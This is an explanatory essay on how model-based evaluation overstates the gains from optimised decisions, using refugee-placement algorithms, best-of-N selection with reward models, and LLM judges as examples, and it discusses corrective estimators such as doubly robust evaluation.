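The corrections and guarantees so far protect mainly against chance. They do little about an outcome model that is wrong in the same way every time, and analysts rely on outcome models when there are many possible actions, as in refugee placement. When a refugee family without ties in the United States arrives, a resettlement agency has to choose among several dozen locations, each with limited capacity. The agency records who has a job after 90 days, because few other measures of welfare are available so soon.

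In 2018, researchers at the Immigration Policy Lab, based at Stanford and ETH Zurich, proposed making these placements with an algorithm. They trained a separate model for each location on earlier arrivals and predicted every later refugee's chance of employment in every location. The algorithm then assigned families to maximise the average prediction. The researchers estimated the gain by comparing the same predictions with the actual employment rate. Stanford University's *Impact Brief* reports that, by this method, better placement would have raised employment among asylum seekers in Switzerland from 15% to 26%. A second team evaluated its algorithm for a US agency in much the same way. The two teams' published gains range from 22% to 75%.

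### A simulation with nothing to gain

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin wanted to know what this method reports when placement can't help anyone. For *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, they built a simulated version of the US problem, using the published distributions of age, education, nationality and other traits. They also copied the share of refugees sent to each of 43 locations. A refugee with traits $x$ in location $t$ finds work with probability

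$$\tfrac12 f_X(x)+\tfrac12 f_L(t),$$

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. A good location helps everyone equally, so once every location is full, moving people around can't change the total. Take two refugees with personal scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and two locations with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 and one place each. If the stronger candidate gets the better location, the chances of employment are 0.7 and 0.2. If they swap, the chances are 0.5 and 0.4. The expected number of jobs is 0.9 either way.

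The researchers trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used each to place 250 groups of 1,000 new arrivals. One was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets weak effects to zero. The others were random forests and boosted trees. All three gave well-calibrated and fairly accurate predictions, but the estimated gains were positive for all three when the true gain was zero. The estimated gains were around 60% with boosted trees, the kind of model used in the 2018 method. The other two models had smaller biases, but Bastani and colleagues warn that this order reverses under other simulation settings.

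The second placement team had also checked its estimate by bootstrapping. It resampled the training data many times, refitted the model each time and scored the original placement with each refitted model. The estimated gains stayed positive and close together, which the team took as evidence that the estimate was robust. Bastani and colleagues ran the same check in their simulation with 250 resamples. The lasso model's false gain didn't shrink at all, and the boosted trees' false gain shrank but stayed large. The random forests' false gain mostly disappeared, although in other versions of the simulation their estimates were sometimes well above or below the truth.

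A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original refugees, so some chance errors in the original data carry over to the refitted models. Errors caused by the form of the model carry over in full.

### Why splitting the data does not help

Suppose an analyst fits one model to choose a policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Let $R(x,t)$ be the second model's prediction minus the true average outcome. The estimated value of policy $\pi$ is then off by

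$$\mathbb E\big[R(x,\pi(x))\big],$$

the model's average error on the placements that the policy chooses. If the errors come only from noise, the second model's errors have nothing to do with the first model's choices, and they average out to zero. But if both models overrate the same placements, the policy favours those placements and the second model confirms the mistake.

A model of the wrong form can cause this even with unlimited data. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a treatment can have any strength $t$ from 0 to 1, and the log contains strengths drawn uniformly at random. Say the true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls back to 0 at $t=1$. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. Its least-squares slope is

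$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathbb E[t\,y]}{\mathbb E[t^2]}=\frac{1+0.99}{2}=0.995 .$$

The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, with an average squared error of 0.0033. The line always rises, so the optimiser picks $t=1$, where the model predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Each half of a very large log gives the same line, so splitting the log doesn't change the estimate. Real outcomes rarely drop so suddenly, but with many traits and locations, a simple model will overestimate outcomes for some rare combinations, and an optimiser tends to select them.

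The second example uses a model of the right form. Refugees can go to location A ($t=0$) or B ($t=1$), and each has one trait $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution. The true outcome is $x$ plus noise in both locations, so placement makes no difference. The analyst fits

$$\hat y=\beta_1t+\beta_2x+\beta_3tx .$$

The correct coefficients are 0, 1 and 0. But suppose 99% of past refugees went to B. Then $x$ and $tx$ are equal in 99% of rows, and the data say little about how to divide the effect between them. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, divides it about equally, because two coefficients of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single coefficient of 1. With a penalty of 0.1, the coefficients come out at 0.50 and 0.45. Rounding both to 0.5 gives these predictions:

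| Trait $x$ | True average outcome in A or B | Predicted in A | Predicted in B | Chosen location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | A |

The policy sends everyone with a negative $x$ to A, where the model underestimates how badly they will do. Averaged over all refugees, the predicted gain is $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi})\approx0.20$, but the true gain is zero. A standard accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. The model is wrong only in A, which has 1% of the rows, so the mistake adds only 0.0025 to an average squared error of about 1.

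Suppose we split the data into two halves of 1,000 refugees, each with ten in A. Without a penalty, the estimate of $\beta_3$ is zero on average, with a standard error of about a third. Choosing and evaluating the policy on the same half gives an average false gain of about 0.11. Evaluating it on the other half gives zero on average, because the second estimate of $\beta_3$ is as likely to be negative as positive. With the penalty, the estimate of $\beta_3$ is near 0.5 in both halves, so evaluating the policy on the second half gives the same false gain of 0.20. The error would shrink toward zero if the share of refugees in A stayed fixed and the analyst relaxed the penalty as the log grew, but logs often contain combinations too rare for that.

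Fitting a separate model for each location can cause a similar error. Suppose strong candidates have a 50% chance of finding work anywhere and weak ones 10%. A large city's model has enough data to learn this, but a small city's model predicts 30% for everyone. If there is one candidate of each type and each city can take one person, the algorithm sends the strong candidate to the large city and the weak one to the small city. It predicts an average of 40%, a gain of a third over the true 30%. Bastani and colleagues attribute the boosted trees' especially large bias to their instability, but this uneven smoothing probably contributed too.

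### How often researchers use the method

To find out how common model-based evaluation is, Bastani and colleagues searched papers published in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. Their keywords matched 875 papers, which they narrowed to 111 by using a language model to screen titles and abstracts. They then read those 111 and found 55 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. All but two of these evaluated the decision with a model.

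Of those 53 papers, 35 used exactly the same model to choose the decision and to evaluate it. Many defended their estimates by citing the model's accuracy (25 papers) or stability (19), but the ridge model is also accurate and stable. Four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data, which doesn't help in either example. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers only papers from one journal that claimed an improvement in the abstract, so the share may differ elsewhere. It also doesn't measure how much of any paper's reported gain is false.

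### The reply, using real placements

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to both placement teams before publishing it, and they emphasise that a simulation can't show that the real algorithms are ineffective. The Immigration Policy Lab responded with new estimates. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) looked at refugees whom the agency happened to send to the place the algorithm would have chosen. They used self-normalised importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator.

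They analysed two overlapping groups of arrivals. For the first, they kept the data, models and placements from 2018. For the second, which covers all of 2016, they used newer tree models and tested two versions of the algorithm, one that places all refugees at once and one that places them as they arrive.

The agency placed refugees almost at random in the past, so a location's share of placements can serve as its logging probability. But some case officers may have considered refugees' traits, so the researchers also estimated the probabilities from those traits. In some analyses they pooled all locations with less than 1% of placements, which avoids the largest weights. An agency using the pooled version would distribute the refugees assigned to the pool at random among its locations.

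The table gives all ten analyses, with gains in percentage points over actual employment of about 34% and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Placements | Logging probabilities | Model-based | Doubly robust | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study | Shares | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| 2018 study, pooled | Shares | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
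| 2018 study | Estimated | 13.2 | 11.0 (−1.2 to 23.1) | 13.0 (0.6 to 25.3) |
| 2018 study, pooled | Estimated | 12.5 | 17.5 (8.0 to 27.1) | 20.7 (10.6 to 30.9) |
| 2016, all at once | Shares | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| 2016, on arrival | Shares | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
| 2016, all at once, pooled | Shares | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
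| 2016, on arrival, pooled | Shares | 6.5 | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |
| 2016, all at once | Estimated | 8.4 | 8.6 (3.1 to 14.0) | 8.3 (1.1 to 15.5) |
| 2016, on arrival | Estimated | 6.8 | 19.7 (0.4 to 39.0) | 17.8 (1.2 to 34.4) |

Every estimate is positive, and the doubly robust estimate is higher than the model-based one in seven of the ten analyses. Six of the 20 intervals include zero, and a seventh has a lower limit of zero. Bansak and colleagues tried a second doubly robust estimator. For each location, it replaces the logging probability with the share of refugees the algorithm assigned there who had actually gone there. Its intervals excluded zero in all ten analyses. But if none of the refugees the algorithm assigned to a location had gone there, this estimator has no outcomes with which to correct the model for that location.

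These results make it unlikely that the whole gain is false, but they are less informative about whether the model overestimated it. In the first row, the true gain could be nearly twice the model's estimate or slightly below zero. The ten analyses also share many refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent analyses would be.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the winner's curse because smoothing made the predictions too cautious. A model that understates real differences in how well refugees and locations suit each other can still find good placements, and will then understate the gain. Smoothing can also create a difference that doesn't exist, as in the ridge example, and which effect is larger depends on the data and the model. For 2016, the researchers fitted one pooled model to all the small locations, which should limit uneven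 smoothing, and the model-based gains were smaller than in the 2018 study. The refugees and placements also changed, so this is only suggestive evidence that pooling reduced the estimated gains.

All these estimates assume that one refugee's chance of a job doesn't depend on where the others go. If the algorithm sent many people with similar skills to the same city, they might compete for the same jobs, and data from the old placements wouldn't show that effect.

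A randomised trial can measure the gain without an outcome model or importance weights. Stanford HAI describes one that began in Switzerland in 2020, in which about half of the asylum seekers get a recommendation from GeoMatch, the lab's placement tool, which aims to maximise employment after three years. Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* says officials had used the tool for more than 1,000 families, but the employment results were not yet ready to analyse. The lab is also working on a pilot with the Dutch government, according to Stanford University's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*.

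### Choosing policies that a noisy test can confirm

The wide intervals in the reply come from having many locations. Suppose a policy keeps each location's share of refugees the same but changes who goes where. With $K$ locations, $N$ test refugees and an employment rate of $v$, the variance of importance sampling is about

$$\frac{v\,(K-1)}{N}.$$

With 43 locations, 1,000 refugees and a 34% employment rate, the standard error is 12 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 143,000 refugees. Bastani and colleagues consider logs of around 30,000 rows especially risky for this kind of problem, because they are large enough to train a convincing model but too small to check the resulting policy.

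Unknown logging probabilities are another source of error. In the 2016 analysis of placements made on arrival, switching from shares to estimated probabilities raised the doubly robust estimate of the gain from 11.3 to 19.7 points and more than doubled the width of its interval.

The same three researchers had already proposed a method for working with noisy tests in an earlier paper, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. The method weighs a policy's expected gain against its expected $z$-score in a later test. It starts from the logging policy and changes each person's action probabilities most where the predicted effect is large and the outcome is easy to measure.

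Suppose a log records 200 people, each assigned by coin toss to a training course or no course. The course raises everyone's outcome by 0.2. Outcomes are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the people and 2 for the rest.

| Policy | Expected gain over the coin toss | Expected $z$-score |
|---|---|---|
| Course for everyone | 0.100 | 0.97 |
| Course for all of the steadier half and a 53% chance for the noisier half | 0.053 | 2.06 |

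The second policy gives up almost half the gain but is much more likely to pass the test. It stays close to the coin toss for the noisier half, so that half's outcomes largely cancel when the test compares the policy with the coin toss. A team could use the second policy first and collect more data on the noisier half.

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in which pharmacy customers received either no message or a random one of 22 text messages encouraging them to get a flu vaccine. A model trained on 474,667 customers predicted that choosing the best option for each person would raise vaccinations by 20%. Importance sampling on another 203,429 customers estimated the gain at 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The new method found a policy with a similar estimated gain that was significant at the 95% level, and another with about half the gain that was significant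 at the 99% level. The first policy randomised the message for about half the customers, and the second for all of them. The researchers appear to have picked these two policies by their test results, so the statistical significance is probably somewhat overstated. The paper also gives a rule for choosing a policy before the test, which avoids this problem.

A simulation of refugee placement used 9,455 test refugees and three levels of benefit from matching. The model predicted very large gains at all three levels, even when matching couldn't help. In that case, none of the new method's policies passed the test. When matching helped a little, the policy with the highest predicted employment failed the test, but some of the new method's policies passed at the 99% level.

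The new method still uses a model to choose the policy, and the model's predictions of the gain remain far too high. The test on separate outcomes protects against this error, but it requires known or well-estimated logging probabilities. The method's policies also usually assign placements partly at random, so a resettlement agency would have to place some families by lottery, although its past placements were already close to random.

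### Searching over rewards as well as policies

An agency that scores placements by employment after 90 days might later use the same log to study wages, employment after a year, or whether families stayed in their assigned city. A model-based estimate needs a new outcome model for each reward, and each model has its own systematic errors. An analyst who reports the reward with the largest estimated gain is therefore also selecting among those errors. This is an inference from the two worked examples, because none of these studies compared several rewards on one log.

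Suppose a policy has no effect on any of 20 rewards, but its estimated gains average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the rewards. If these errors are independent and normal, the largest estimated gain will average 58%. Training a second set of models on a held-out log won't help if those models have the same errors. Correcting for 20 comparisons won't remove the average error of 30% either. Rewards with similar models will share some errors, which reduces the extra bias from picking the largest gain but not the average error.

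A doubly robust estimate doesn't have this problem if the logging probabilities are correct and the test log is separate. The usual corrections for multiple comparisons then apply, but the intervals are wide. For the first row of the refugee table, a Bonferroni correction for 20 rewards would widen the doubly robust interval from ±14 to about ±22 percentage points.

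## Language models: scoring logged answers with reward models and judges chosen later

Logs of language-model answers contain the answers themselves, so an analyst can rescore them at any time with a new rubric, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), or a judge (another language model prompted to grade answers). A resettlement agency, by contrast, can study wages only if someone recorded them. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator, so trying ten more rewards on the same answers costs very little.

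Some rewards depend on what people did, such as whether a user solved a problem or complained, and the log records this only for the answer the user saw. Analysts need off-policy evaluation for these rewards. If a reward depends on the text alone, they can run the candidate system on the logged prompts and score its answers directly.

### Importance weights for long answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer's importance weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If a candidate model gives each token of a 200-token logged answer 5% more probability than the logging model did, the weight is about 17,000. If it gives each token 5% less, the weight is about 0.00004. Many companies that sell access to models don't reveal these probabilities.

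In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used such weights to retrain a reward model as the language model trained with it drifted from the one that wrote the logged answers. To control the variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01 and leaves almost no correction. In one summarisation test, the method won 68.6% of comparisons after one retraining, against 59.6% for standard training. Keeping the old reward model and changing only the drift penalty gave 67.5%, so the weights contributed little at that stage.

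The weights stay manageable when the candidate policy only makes a small choice, such as which of several answers to return or whether to use a tool. The same model still writes the text, so its probabilities cancel out of the ratio.

### Best-of-N selection

A best-of-N system draws $N$ answers to each prompt and returns the one that a score function, such as a reward model, ranks highest. A larger $N$ gives the system more good answers to choose from, but also more chances to pick an answer with an inflated score, which is the winner's curse within a single prompt.

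In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose $N$ when the goal is a separate reward, such as whether the answer is correct. Their log has one answer and one observed reward per prompt. They can draw more answers from the model but can't see the probabilities it assigns to text.

They need only the rank of each answer's score. For a logged answer $a$, let $F$ be the probability that a fresh answer to the same prompt scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If different answers never tie, $F-F^-$ is the probability of drawing $a$ itself. The system returns $a$ when all $N$ draws score no higher than $a$ and at least one of them is $a$, which has probability $F^N-(F^-)^N$. The importance weight is therefore

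$$w_N=\frac{F^N-(F^-)^N}{F-F^-}\;\approx\;N F^{N-1}\quad\text{when exact repeats are rare.}$$

With $N=8$, an answer that outscores 90% of others has a weight of 3.8, and a median answer has a weight of 0.06. The weight never exceeds $N$, however long the answer is.

To estimate the rank, the analyst draws a pool of extra answers for each prompt and counts how many score lower than the logged one. Suppose $N$ is 3 and three of the four answers in the pool score lower. Putting ¾ into the approximate formula gives 1.69, but this estimate is biased upward because squaring a noisy fraction inflates it on average. Schweisthal and colleagues consider every pair of answers in the pool. The logged answer scores higher than both answers in three of the six pairs, so its weight is 3 × 3/6 = 1.5, an estimate that is right on average. The pool must contain at least $N-1$ answers.

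The estimators then work as in the eight-row log. Importance sampling uses the estimated weights $\hat w_{i,N}$. For each prompt, the model-based estimate, which the paper calls the plug-in, averages the predicted reward $\hat\mu$ of the top-scoring answer over all groups of $N$ answers; call this average $\hat m_{i,N}$. With $y_i$ for the logged reward, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat V(N)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat m_{i,N}+\hat w_{i,N}\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

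The analyst can use one pool of answers for every value of $N$ and reuse the weights for any other recorded reward. A new score function changes the policies, but the analyst can compute the new weights just by rescoring the stored answers.

### A simulation where a few bad answers score well

The simulation by Schweisthal and colleagues has 24 possible answers. Sixteen ordinary answers make up 96% of draws and succeed 55% to 85% of the time. The other eight are rare, making up 4% of draws, and succeed 5% to 25% of the time. The score function adds 0.65 to the rare answers' scores, which puts two of them above the best ordinary answer. A system that draws 256 answers and picks the highest-scoring one has a 92% chance of drawing at least one of those two, so its true success rate is 29%, compared with 68% for a single draw. The best listed number of draws, $N=8$, gives a success rate of 75%.

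The researchers also varied the error in the predicted rewards by adding up to 0.6 to the predictions for the rare answers. This error doesn't change what any policy does. They ran 300 repetitions with 4,096 logged answers each, and chose $N$ from the powers of two up to 256. The table shows the average gain in success rate over a single draw when the analyst picks the $N$ with the highest estimate. Brackets show the share of repetitions in which that choice was worse than a single draw.

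| Error in predicted rewards | Model-based | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.071 (0%) | +0.068 (0%) | +0.070 (0%) |
| 0.2 | +0.071 (0%) | +0.068 (0%) | +0.070 (0%) |
| 0.4 | +0.049 (0%) | +0.068 (0%) | +0.070 (0%) |
| 0.6 | −0.380 (100%) | +0.068 (0%) | +0.069 (0%) |

With an error of 0.4, the model predicts success rates of about 0.62 and 0.65 for the two highest-scoring bad answers, well below the 0.85 of the best ordinary answer. With an error of 0.6, it predicts 0.82 and 0.85. The estimate fails suddenly because drawing these bad answers then no longer appears to do much harm, so the model-based estimate is highest at the largest $N$.

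Choosing by a lower confidence bound didn't fix this. The model-based choice still did harm in every repetition, because the bound accounts for noise but not bias. At an error of 0.4 and $N=256$, the model-based estimate was 0.37 too high, but its 95% interval was only 0.004 wide. The doubly robust interval was 0.455 wide and contained the true value in 94% of repetitions.

### Results with real models

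In a more realistic test, Schweisthal and colleagues ran three small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used two reward models as score functions. They stored 512 answers to each problem and knew which were correct. In each of 100 repetitions, they revealed whether one random answer to each of 3,973 problems was correct, chose $N$, and measured the chosen system's accuracy on 1,319 other problems.

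The table gives the average gain over a single draw in percentage points, with the share of harmful choices in brackets where it isn't zero. The methods in the last two columns choose $N$ using a lower bound on the gain that holds simultaneously for every $N$ on the list, and keep $N=1$ if no bound is positive.

| Score function and model | Always 256 | Model-based, highest estimate | Doubly robust, highest estimate | Doubly robust, lower bound | Importance sampling, lower bound |
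|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma | +4.23 | +4.84 | +4.51 | +3.98 | +3.25 |
| OASST, Llama | −0.51 (100%) | +0.33 | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) | +0.01 |
| OASST, Qwen | −1.50 (100%) | −0.28 (100%) | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) | 0.00 (1%) |
| Skywork, Gemma | +23.71 | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 | +16.17 |
| Skywork, Llama | +15.92 | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 | +8.86 |
| Skywork, Qwen | +3.11 | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 | +0.38 |

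For Qwen with the OASST score, a single draw was best, and any larger $N$ did worse. At $N=256$ the true loss was 1.5 points, while the doubly robust estimate had a standard error of nearly 6 points. Choosing the $N$ with the highest estimate often selected a large $N$ whose estimate was too high by chance. With importance sampling, this happened in 77% of repetitions. Choosing by the lower bound avoided most of these mistakes but gave up some of the gain where a large $N$ worked well.

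The model-based estimates were badly biased, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value for $N \ge 4$. Even so, choosing the highest model-based estimate gave a better average gain than choosing the highest doubly robust estimate in all six cases. The model-based estimates had very little noise, and their bias was about the same at every $N$, so it hardly affected the ranking. The test favoured the model-based method because its predictions came from the same score that ranked the answers. The simulation shows how badly the method can fail when its bias changes with $N$.

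The doubly robust lower bound did harm in 14% of repetitions for Qwen, more than the 5% that its guarantee allows in a large log. Poor overlap was probably the reason. At $N=256$, a logged answer that ranks first among the 512 in its pool has a weight of 256, and one that ranks second has a weight of about 128. Only about eight of the 3,973 problems should have a logged answer that ranks first, but those eight carry about half of the total weight. If the model is usually right, all eight answers may happen to be correct, which makes the estimate too high and its interval too narrow.

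The effective sample size fell from 3,973 at $N=1$ to about 25 at $N=256$. With a large pool and few ties, it is roughly $2n/N$, so an analyst can calculate beforehand which values of $N$ the log supports. Requiring an effective sample size of at least 200 would limit $N$ to about 40 here. When the researchers added $N=512$ to the list, the harmful share for Qwen rose from 14% to 33%.

Their simultaneous bound covers the choice of $N$ for one score function. A company that also chose between the two reward models would have 16 alternatives to a single draw, and the bound would have to cover all of them.

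### A health coach judged by two standards

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, evaluated much smaller choices. Their assistant discussed users' health data with them, and each action combined one of four tool options (none, web search, code or email) with a concise or detailed style. Seven students produced 350 turns and rated 280 of them. The objective reward was +1 for a successful tool call and −1 for a failed one, plus a small engagement score. The combined reward included satisfaction, with weights that the researchers fixed beforehand according to the user's health literacy.

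| Policy | Objective reward | Satisfaction | Combined reward (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

The policy of never using a tool ranked first under the objective reward and under satisfaction, but the policy of always using one ranked first under the combined reward. The combined reward can reverse the order because it gives tool success more weight for users with high literacy. The intervals for the two policies overlap, so the log doesn't show clearly which is better even under the combined reward.

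The satisfaction estimates also look wrong. Ozolcer and Bae standardised the ratings, which sets their average to zero, yet all four policies score about −0.6. One policy always uses tools and another never does, so the logged average should lie between their scores unless the style choices make a big difference. A large error common to all four estimates seems more likely.

The assistant's logging probabilities were unknown, and the fitted probabilities for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average. Always using a tool seemed to harm users with low literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but the pilot had only seven users in four groups, an average of fewer than two per group. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated single turns and don't claim to have estimated long-run value, so the pilot can't show whether any policy improves a user's health.

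### When users choose the model

In many logs, users pick the model themselves. Someone who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and then rate it highly, even if most people would prefer a different one. Importance weights can't remove this bias if the log doesn't record the user's taste.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random. They use the experiment to learn $r^*(x,m)$, the average rating of output $m$ for prompt $x$, then rerun each model $a$ on the stored prompts:

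$$q(x,a)=\mathbb E_{m\sim a(x)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big].$$

The experiment and the reruns are provably enough to determine each model's value, and the log can only reduce the random error. The proof assumes that the user's taste affects the output only through the prompt. This assumption fails in long conversations where the user keeps steering the model.

The researchers tested six ways of estimating $r^*$ on one stored summary from each of 20 models for each of 48 news articles. A language model had graded the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. When the reward was a weighted average of these grades, the methods that used the log's ratings recommended the best models. They then rescored the same summaries with a reward that focused on each user group's main priority, penalised unsupported claims and required a score of about 0.9. With this reward, the method that used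 only the experiment did best, with an average loss of 0.038 compared with 0.042 for the next method.

A second test used stored patches for software bugs. When the reward mostly measured a patch's size and focus, the best method used the log only to learn features. When the weight on fixing the bug exceeded about 0.25, methods that used the log's ratings did better. An analyst who writes a new reward may therefore also need a new estimator, which is another choice that could depend on the results.

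The summaries, patches and scores were real, but Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the users' choices by resampling. Their results over 30 random seeds therefore don't show how well any of the methods corrects the bias in a real usage log.

### How much the judge can change

Changing a judge's instructions can reverse a comparison between two models even when the answers stay the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' stored answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. On a scale where 50 is a tie, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 53.0 and 53.9 under the four sets that asked for reasoning before the verdict, and between 49.4 and 49.9 under the four that asked only for a verdict. An analyst who chose the instructions afterwards could report a win for either model.

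An analyst can get different results to choose from just by running the same judge again. Yorke ran the default instructions three times, and on average 21.2% of individual outcomes differed between two runs. The overall score moved by only about a point, but that was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini from 11th to 7th and back to 11th on a leaderboard of 28 models. Yorke chose two closely matched models, so these changes are probably larger than usual.

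The choice of judging model can matter more than the instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models and found that the choice of model was the largest source of variation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that 18.5% of outcomes from four-judge panels changed when one judge came from the same model family as a competitor.

In *ValueBlindBench* (2026), three judges each scored the same 1,000 investment decisions, and the researchers tested 36 differences between systems. One judge's scores gave 27 significant differences, another's 23 and the third's 19. These counts are corrected for the 36 tests but not for the choice among three judges.

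### Nobody yet corrects for the number of judges

As of early December 2026, no published method appears to correct for the number of judges or rubrics tried on the same log. The closest work addresses selection among models or instructions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reduces the inflation in leaderboard scores caused by picking the top model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that rewrite their own instructions and reuse the same test items to choose among the rewrites. It finds about as much inflation as sampling noise predicts.

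*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for evaluating prompts found by automated search. SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate set of test items, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. It gives simultaneous intervals for several search budgets. But in the main experiments, a prompt with 80% accuracy gets only 1.05 times the weight of one with 75%, so SIREN estimates the value of picking almost at random from the shortlist, which can be well below that of the best prompt.

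These methods could be adapted to judges, but the analyst first has to decide what a judge's score means. If the score defines the goal, each judge is a different reward, and the corrections for a list of rewards apply. Eight judges and eight values of $N$ make 64 comparisons, so a one-sided Bonferroni test at the 5% level would require 3.16 standard errors instead of the 1.64 for a single comparison. Simulating the errors jointly would usually give a lower threshold than Bonferroni.

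If the judge stands in for human opinion, all judges estimate the same value, and any disagreement between them is error. An analyst can estimate and correct a judge's error by having people rate a random sample of answers, then adding the average difference (human minus judge) to the judge's average score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example with 30 human ratings per condition. Uncorrected judge scores produced a false finding every time, while the human ratings alone did so 3.7% of the time. Combining the two was as informative as 47 human ratings per condition.

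Until a correction for judges exists, the simplest protection is to limit the choice of judge. Yorke recommends fixing a small set of judge instructions beforehand, running each one more than once and reporting all the results. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) chose one of three candidate judges based on its prediction error on older models, then repeated the analysis with all three and got similar results.

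An analyst who expects to revise the judge after seeing results can reserve some prompts and score their answers only after the judge's instructions are final. This removes the advantage a judge gets from chance, but not a bias that several judges share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* examined 15 judges and found that cheap ones strongly favoured long answers while the most capable ones did not. Several cheap judges could therefore agree on the wrong winner on the reserved prompts too, and only human ratings of some of those answers would reveal the mistake.
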